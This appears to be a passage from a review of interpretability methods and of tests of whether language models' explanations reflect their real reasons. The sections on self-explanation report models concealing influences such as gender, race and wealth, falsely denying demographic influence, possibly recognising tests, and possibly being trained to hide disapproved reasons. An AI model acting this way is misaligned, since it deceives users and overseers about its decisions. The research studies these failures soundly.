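Attribution patching is a first-order Taylor approximation. It is exact if the output is linear between *a* and *ã*, but it can be badly wrong about large changes. Suppose a component feeds a logistic function that gives the probability of "positive", and patching moves the component's activation from 4 to −4. The probability falls from 0.98 to 0.02, a change of −0.96. But the gradient at 4 is only 0.018, so attribution patching estimates a change of −0.14. Averaging the gradient over five points between 4 and −4, as integrated gradients does, gives −0.97. Measuring the effect on the model's scores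 before it converts them to probabilities would avoid the logistic curve, but the layers between the component and the scores are nonlinear too.

### What each kind of method can support

Joshi and colleagues list the estimand that each family of methods implicitly targets. The table combines their list with the claims they think the evidence can and cannot support.

| Method | What it estimates | Supported claim | Unsupported claim |
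|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Sensitivity of the output near one input, or a feature's contribution relative to a chosen baseline | The output for this text is sensitive to this word | The word matters to the model in general |
| Probing | Whether a simple classifier can separate cases with and without a concept | The concept is decodable from this layer | The model uses the concept |
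| Activation patching and circuit analysis | The effect of replacing an internal state | Patching this component changes the output on the tested prompts | This component is the mechanism, or is necessary |
| Sparse autoencoders and principal components | Factors that reconstruct the activations well under a constraint such as sparsity | These factors describe the activations compactly | These are the model's own concepts |
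| Methods with identifiability assumptions | Structure that the data determine up to stated ambiguities, such as order and scale | The structure is recoverable if the assumptions hold | The model computes with whatever is recoverable |

Joshi and colleagues sort evidence into associations, interventions and counterfactuals, and treat feature attribution as association because it does not intervene on the process that generates the data. That seems too strict for LIME and SHAP, which run the model on altered inputs. They also hold that patching cannot show what a particular run would have produced, since a counterfactual requires a structural model of everything held fixed. But a deterministic network is itself such a model. Once its input and weights are fixed, there are no hidden background factors to infer, so running the patched network shows what it would have produced for that input.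 Their warning applies more strongly to claims about mechanisms. In the min(1, A + B) network, patching A is sufficient to change the output, but A is neither necessary nor the only route.

Such overstatement may be common. Joshi and colleagues had a language model, with human oversight, compare 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed, often because of verbs such as "encodes". The count depends on how one reads those verbs, so it includes ambiguous wording as well as error.

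### Scoring internal methods with pairs of inputs

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, score internal methods on fixed pairs of original and counterfactual inputs. One part of this benchmark concerns circuits, which are sets of components and connections that are supposed to carry out a task. A typical task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". To test a circuit, they set everything outside it to the values from the counterfactual input and check how much of the model's preference for the right answer survives. If *m* is the difference between the scores of the two competing answers, the circuit's faithfulness is

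*f* = [*m*(circuit) − *m*(empty circuit)] / [*m*(full model) − *m*(empty circuit)].

A value of 1 means the circuit's preference is as strong as the full model's. The final score averages the distance |1 − *f*| over circuits of many sizes, so 0 is best. The table shows this score for two small models on the name task and for one of them on multiple-choice questions about colours. The last column, from a network trained to contain a known circuit, gives the probability that a method ranks a true connection above a false one, so higher is better.

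| Method | Names: GPT-2 | Names: Qwen-2.5 | Colours: Qwen-2.5 | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Information flow routes (no intervention) | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

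Exact patching often does worse than its approximations. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. Exact patching takes so much compute that they ran it on only a few examples, and it measures each connection alone, whereas the test removes many at once. Attribution patching, one of the approximations, also treats connections separately, so the shortage of examples may matter more. In either case, an exact estimate of a single connection's effect can be a poor guide to the effect of a whole circuit.

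The benchmark also tests whether an intervention changes only the intended concept. Suppose a method is used to identify where a model stores a city's country. Copying that part of the activations from one city to another should change the model's answer about the country, but not its answers about the continent or language. Half of the test prompts ask about the targeted attribute and half about another one. Copying the entire activation vector succeeded about half of the time, as expected if it changes every attribute. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a set of directions to make such swaps work, had the best results. Its accuracy on Gemma-2, averaged over layers, was 75% for continent, 62% for language and 57% for country, so even the best method often failed to change only the intended attribute. Features from sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many rarely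 active parts, scored 64%, 53% and 49%, slightly below the network's ordinary dimensions.

Training an intervention to succeed raises another problem, because it may create the behaviour it is supposed to reveal. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, examined this with 29 grammatical tasks. "The author near the senators" calls for "is", and "The authors near the senators" calls for "are". They take one direction in the activations for the singular sentence, replace the value along it with the value from the plural sentence, and measure

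log [ *p*(is)/*p*(are) before × *p*(are)/*p*(is) after ].

If an intervention changes the probabilities of "is" and "are" from 0.8 and 0.1 to 0.2 and 0.6, the score is log(8 × 3), or 3.2. A score of zero means no effect. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters, directions from DAS averaged 9.95, directions from linear probes 3.42, and random directions 0.01. But DAS can also make a model produce arbitrary answers unrelated to grammar. After Arora and colleagues adjusted for performance on such an arbitrary task, probes scored 3.79 and DAS 2.48, and probes scored higher for every model with at least 160 million parameters. A large effect from a trained direction is therefore weak evidence that the model was already using that direction. The same caution applies to the proxies trained on swaps of internal states.

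### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it involved many tests and didn't correct for multiple comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a similar result for BERT with random weights. Across 300 film reviews, several of the main directions of variation in its activations correlated with the reviews' sentiment, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance.

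The remedy it proposes is a null hypothesis of random computation. One applies the same method to *B* networks with the same architecture and random weights, and computes

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (*B* + 1).

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a result is significant at the usual 5% level only if it beats all 20.

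In a test with 1,000 film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did. The test can also confirm a finding, as it did for probes that predict the locations of places from Pythia-160M, a small language model. In the last layers, these probes did significantly better than probes on networks that kept the model's word embeddings but had random values for all other weights.

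The comparison with the salmon is slightly unfair because a dead fish contains no information about photographs, while a random network still gives each word its own pattern of numbers. The average over a review therefore reflects which words occur in it, and a probe can learn that "awful" goes with bad reviews. The probe's accuracy is probably real, but it would be wrong to credit it to something that BERT learned. A trained layer that fails the test may still contain the concept, but its probe score is no evidence of learning.

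Comparison with a random network or circuit is often more reassuring for interventions. Vig and colleagues found a total effect of 112 on their occupation sentences for GPT-2 small and 0.12 for a random version of it. In *MIB*, most intervention-based methods did far better than random circuits. But this is a weak test, and passing it doesn't show that an explanation is unique.

### How much circuits vary

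Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample. The importance of a connection *e* is its average patching effect over a population of input pairs,

μ<sub>e</sub> = E[*S*(*e*, *x*, *x̃*)],

and researchers estimate it from the pairs they have. They then keep the connections with the highest scores. In GPT-2 small, where exact patching was affordable, the effect of a typical connection had a standard deviation of about half its mean. With attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

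A connection can matter for one text and not for another, just as an ICaCE can differ from the CaCE, so variation between inputs is not necessarily an error. But it makes the average estimated from a sample less precise. With 100 independent pairs, the standard error is 5% of the mean if the standard deviation is half the mean, and 10% if the two are equal. Connections within that margin of the cutoff enter or leave the circuit by chance. More pairs would shrink the margin but would not remove the bias that attribution patching has when the output responds nonlinearly to the patched activation.

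Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap to measure how much a circuit changes when the data are resampled. They drew 100 new datasets from the original one, sampling with replacement, and searched for a circuit in each. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in at least one of them. The index averaged 0.56 over three models and three tasks. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their connections. When they paraphrased the prompts instead of resampling them, the index was 0.80.

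Analytical choices can affect the circuit more than the sample does. On a task where Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has to name a later year than the one in the prompt, one setting produced a circuit with 28 connections and another produced one with 10, and the two circuits shared three connections. Each disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the inputs, so accuracy is no reason to prefer either. The name task provides weaker evidence. Its circuits had between 3 and 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of inputs, so their instability mainly shows that circuits vary when they match the model poorly.

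Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Resampling can also help to build circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry to a competition based on *MIB*. The entry dropped connections whose scores changed sign between resamples, and also changed how it selected the rest. Its error for Qwen-2.5 on the name task was 0.01, among the best. But its error for Llama-3.1 on the colour questions was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for attribution patching with integrated gradients, so stability under resampling does not guarantee faithfulness.

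Some circuits differ because the experiments that found them estimate different quantities, not because the results are unstable. Replacing a name with a random one tests how the model prefers the right name to a random name, while swapping the two names in the sentence tests how the model tells them apart. The resulting circuits may differ and still both be correct. Méloux and colleagues make the same point about adding noise to the input, where changing the amount of noise changes the estimand.

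### The case for treating patching as an exact experiment

Researchers who patch networks might argue that most of this caution applies to fields with worse data. Vig and colleagues point out that Holland's fundamental problem of causal inference does not arise inside a network, because it can process the same sentence with and without a patch. Nothing else changes between the two runs, so there is no confounding or measurement noise. Even *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that fixing the model and the intervention uniquely determines a mediation effect.

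Patching measures the effect of one patch on one pair of inputs exactly. A confidence interval for that number would be meaningless, since repeating the run gives the same result. Uncertainty arises when researchers use gradients instead of patching, or generalise to inputs they haven't run. It also arises when they pick the strongest of 144 heads, because the sample will tend to overstate that head's average effect, so they should measure it again on new inputs. If two components can each produce the behaviour, exact measurements of both will not determine which one to call the mechanism.

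Researchers can eliminate sampling error when they can test every prompt in the set they want to study. For arithmetic, Mueller and colleagues generated about 75,000 prompts from every pair of one-digit and two-digit numbers, using six phrasings for each operation. Patching a component on all of them would give its exact average effect for that set. Researchers can't list every possible restaurant review, so an average over the available ones needs a confidence interval.

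## Testing the reasons language models give for their own answers

Users can also ask a language model why it gave an answer, and its prose explanation implies which parts of the question mattered. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was more qualified to be a nurse. Asked 100 times, it chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations cited the applicants' traits and skills in 85% of cases, their age in 62% and their gender in none. The researchers then swapped only the genders. The model chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, though it should still have preferred the 26-year-old if gender were irrelevant. Its explanations again never cited gender.

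### From written reasons to a score

Matton and colleagues turned this comparison into a procedure for whole datasets. A second language model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in each question and sorts them into categories such as identity and behaviour. It then rewrites the question to remove one concept or change its value, for example by swapping the genders of two people. Everything else should stay fixed, so the test measures direct effects. The model being explained answers the original and each rewritten version 50 times, giving its reasoning before each answer.

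The effect of a concept is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers after and before the change, averaged over the possible changes:

effect = average over changes of Σ<sub>y</sub> *p*′(*y*) log [*p*′(*y*) / *p*(*y*)].

*p*(*y*) and *p*′(*y*) are the probabilities of answer *y* before and after the change. In the nursing example, the probabilities move from (0.26, 0.74) to (0.70, 0.30), which gives an effect of 0.42. Unlike the ICaCE, this number doesn't indicate which answer became more likely.

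Fifty answers give only a rough estimate of a probability, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points when the true value is near one half. Matton and colleagues therefore fit a hierarchical Bayesian model to all the questions together. For each change, the log-odds of an answer relative to a reference answer are

α + β*I*, with β ~ Normal(0, σ<sub>category</sub>),

where *I* is 1 for the rewritten question and 0 for the original. All concepts in a category share the same σ. If identity rarely matters in the dataset, σ is small and the model shrinks noisy estimates for identity towards zero. If identity often matters, σ is large and the estimates can be large too. The average of β is zero because being rich might favour one answer in one question and a different answer in the next.

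GPT-4o labels which concepts each explanation presents as having influenced the answer. The faithfulness score is the correlation, across the concepts in a question, between each concept's effect on the answer and how often the explanations cite it as an influence.

One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, while the rich man checks the oven. The model has to say who is "generally incompetent" or choose "undetermined".

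| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: cited | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |

The correlation is 0.71 for GPT-3.5 and −0.50 for GPT-4o. Since three concepts are too few for a reliable correlation, a second hierarchical model pulls each question's score towards the dataset average. The final scores are 0.72 for GPT-3.5 and −0.34 for GPT-4o, and the 90% credible interval for GPT-4o still runs from −0.92 to 0.28.

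### Hidden bias and hidden caution

Matton and colleagues tested language models on 30 questions from a social bias dataset (BBQ) and 30 from medical licensing exams (MedQA). The table shows the average scores with 90% credible intervals.

| Explained model | Social bias | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
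| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The weakest model has the highest scores, and the small Llama-3.1-8B scored even higher on social bias, at 0.81. But the intervals overlap so much that this ordering could be due to chance.

In one question, a Black man fidgets with his pockets, a White woman asks about prices, and the model has to say who was trying to buy drugs. GPT-4o usually replied that it couldn't answer, and chose the person asking about prices 8% of the time. Without the information on race and gender, it chose that person 95% of the time. When the person asking about prices was a Black man instead of a White woman, GPT-4o chose that person more than twice as often as in the original. Its explanations never cited race or gender, so they didn't reveal its social bias or its tendency to refuse when a question mentions social identity. Claude made the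 opposite mistake by citing the people's identities in 54% of its explanations, usually as a reason for not answering, even though it also declined to answer when the question left them out.

In a medical question, a young woman with anorexia collapses at cheerleading practice. Claude's explanations always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07 on its answer, and never mentioned that she was alert and oriented, which had the largest effect, 0.32. Removing the word "anorexic" had an effect of only 0.04, probably because the question still says that she refuses meals and calls herself fat. This is a weakness of the method, because the test then counts against explanations that cite her anorexia even if they are right to.

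As a check, Matton and colleagues looked at five social bias questions that the text clearly answers, such as who stayed in the car. All three models scored 0.95. The researchers also inspected 50 rewritten questions from each dataset and found errors in 6% of the social bias questions and 10% of the medical ones.

A high correlation doesn't guarantee a good explanation, though. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the bake sale question even though its explanations concealed the effect of wealth. On a question about which of two office workers is productive, GPT-4o always cited what the workers were doing and scored 0.80, although no concept had an effect above 0.03. The correlation ignores the absolute size of the effects, so it can't distinguish a concept that matters a lot from one that matters only slightly more than the others.

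### Earlier tests with inserted words

Matton and colleagues' method grew out of tests that insert single words. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, searched for insertions that changed a model's answer, and counted the new explanation as unfaithful if it didn't mention the inserted word. In one case, changing "a suit" to "a blue suit" changed the answer, but the explanation was "A man is not a tall person." They found such failures on up to 59% of the inputs in one dataset. However, an explanation that copies the whole question always passes, and the test doesn't count shifts in probability that leave the top answer unchanged. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, fixed both problems by correlating how much an insertion shifts the model's probabilities with whether the explanation mentions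 the inserted word. On common-sense questions, Llama-2 70B's explanations left out only 24% of the words that changed its answer, but the correlation was 0.08 because the explanations tended to repeat the question.

The correlation has a weakness too, because it depends on how often the inserted words influence the answer. Suppose explanations mention 80% of influential words and 20% of the others. The correlation is 0.60 if half of the words are influential, but 0.17 if only 1.4% are, which was the share for one model and dataset in a later study. In that study, *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) introduced a measure that does not depend on this share. They asked for explanations of different lengths and measured how well each model could mention influential words while leaving out the rest. Across 75 models, the larger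 and more capable ones were more faithful.

Matton and colleagues found the opposite ordering. The difference may be due to their small sample or to the kind of questions they used. Siegel and colleagues point out that on common-sense tasks, an accurate model's real reasons are also the plausible ones, so it can give a plausible explanation without leaving them out. On questions about race and gender, the real reasons can differ from the plausible ones.

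### Predicting what the model will do next

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families by asking whether explanations help others predict their behaviour. The explained model makes a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains it. Five other language models then predict its decision on a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is

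(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, the score is 0.33, since it removes a third of the errors.

The 7,000 pairs of cases came from seven datasets on health, business and ethics, and the cases in a pair differed in at most two features. Every model's explanations helped, with scores between 11% and 37%. This is good evidence that the explanations contain information about the model's behaviour, but much of that information isn't specific to the model's own explanations. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model that belonged to another family but had given the same answer. The scores fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, so the other models' explanations were about nine-tenths as useful.

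Between 5 and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve.

Mayne and colleagues criticise single-concept edits for missing interactions between concepts and for sometimes producing medically inconsistent patients. Their own pairs come from real data, which avoids the inconsistent patients, but a failed prediction can't be traced to the concept the explanation misdescribed. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports that explanations helped both people and language models make predictions, but that the measured benefit depended on how the researchers constructed the counterfactuals.

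### Looking for what goes unmentioned

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) searches for influential concepts without listing them in advance. A language model reads 30 applications and proposes concepts that might matter. For each concept, the method generates two versions of every application, one promoting the concept and one diminishing it, and the model being explained decides on both. The method flags a concept if significantly more decisions flip in one direction than in the other and the model cites the concept as a reason in at most 30% of the flipped pairs.

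Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. The effects their method flagged ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Among these, all the gender effects favoured women and all the race effects favoured minorities. The method also found concepts that earlier manual studies had not covered, such as formal writing in loan applications. To validate the method, the researchers instructed a model to apply a bias without revealing it, and the method detected 34 of 40 such biases.

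A perfectly faithful model could still fall below the 30% threshold. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants with a minority religion, and cited religion in 12.4% of the flipped pairs. Over 2,500 applications, the effect amounts to about 93 more flips in one direction than in the other, and the reported *p*-value implies roughly 350 flipped pairs in total. If religion caused only those 93 flips, and chance or changes in wording caused the rest, a perfectly faithful model would cite religion in about 26% of the pairs, and the method would flag it. Claude's rate of 12.4% is well below that, so the model probably did leave out religion in many cases where it mattered.

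### Whether silence is a denial

Matton and colleagues assume that an explanation that names some parts of a question implies that the others had no influence. This assumption is reasonable for gender in a hiring decision, because a reader would expect the model to disclose its influence. It is less convincing for minor details, because a short explanation can't list everything. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming a hint that changed the answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor prefers another option.

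The tests also differ in how they treat explicit denials. In loan decisions, Grok 4.1 Fast sometimes described an applicant's demographics as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting." Arcuschin and colleagues count this as citing the concept, so their method may flag a model that omits an influence but clear one that falsely denies it. Matton and colleagues' definition would exclude the same statement, because it doesn't imply that the concept had an effect. A false denial is surely worse than an omission, since it misleads even a reader who thought to check for the influence.

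*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tests whether models disclose thoughts that researchers have inserted into their reasoning. For example, the researchers insert a reason to leave Einstein off a list, then ask the model why he is missing. They sort the replies into those that disclose the inserted thought, those that give a different, false reason, and those that give no specific reason.

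Even deciding whether an explanation cites a hint is difficult. Suppose a model mentions that a professor suggested option B, then works through the question and concludes that the answer is "also" B. A keyword search counts the hint as acknowledged, but a language model judging whether the explanation relies on the hint may not. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) found that the choice of classifier changed the overall faithfulness rate by up to 12.9 percentage points, and by 43.4 points for hints that appeal to someone's opinion. Differences of a few points between studies therefore mean little unless the explanations were classified in the same way.

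A model's written explanation also rarely indicates how much a factor affected its answer. How often the model cites a factor is a poor substitute, because a model can cite a minor factor every time. One solution is to have the model make a testable claim. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asks the model to edit the input so that its answer would change, then runs the model on the edited input.

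### Chance and artificial inputs

A model that samples its answers may answer the same question differently each time. Mayne and colleagues estimated how much this limits their scores by running two models repeatedly on the same questions. An observer who always predicted the most likely answer would score 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma-3-27B. The measured scores were about 35% for both, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall. Siegel and colleagues remove this randomness by always taking the most probable word, but a trivial edit to the input can still change the answer when two answers were almost equally probable.

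Asking for reasons can also change the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that asking a model to explain itself can make it less accurate, and argues that existing tests based on altered inputs are unsuitable for self-explanations. This objection seems too strong if the model explains itself on both the original and the altered question. But the results then apply to the model when it explains itself, and may not hold when it only answers.

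The model receives each version separately, so it can't compare them, but if one looks artificial, that may affect its answer and so become part of the measured effect. When Siegel and colleagues kept the most natural 20% of their word insertions, many were still highly unnatural, so they kept only the top 5%. Arcuschin and colleagues' edits included an applicant named Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation.

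A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Mayne and colleagues occasionally saw signs of this and warn that it could distort future evaluations. If a model recognised a bias test, it might answer cautiously in both versions, and the test would miss an effect that appears in ordinary use. More realistic inputs reduce this risk but can't rule it out.

### Training models to disclose

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) used the word-insertion test to train Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The models first learned to predict which insertions would change their own answers. The correlation between predictions and actual changes rose from near zero to over 0.66, but the models still didn't mention the influential words in their explanations. Reinforcement learning then rewarded explanations that mentioned an insertion that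 had changed the answer or left out one that hadn't. The correlation between mention and influence rose from near zero to as much as 0.66, and reached 0.69 on a dataset not used in training.

The improvement carried over poorly to other kinds of edits. After training on random words, Llama became somewhat better at disclosing the influence of a user's stated opinion, but Qwen did not. Training on opinions didn't help either model with random words. The models may therefore have learned to report particular kinds of insertion rather than their reasons in general.

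*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) instead trains a model to reason in a way that lets a simulator predict its answers to changed questions. In one example, the trained model first gave the reasons for its own answer, then wrote that it would defer to the user's opinion. Siegel and colleagues warned in 2025 that optimising such scores alongside human approval could teach models to explain themselves faithfully except where people would disapprove of the real reasons.
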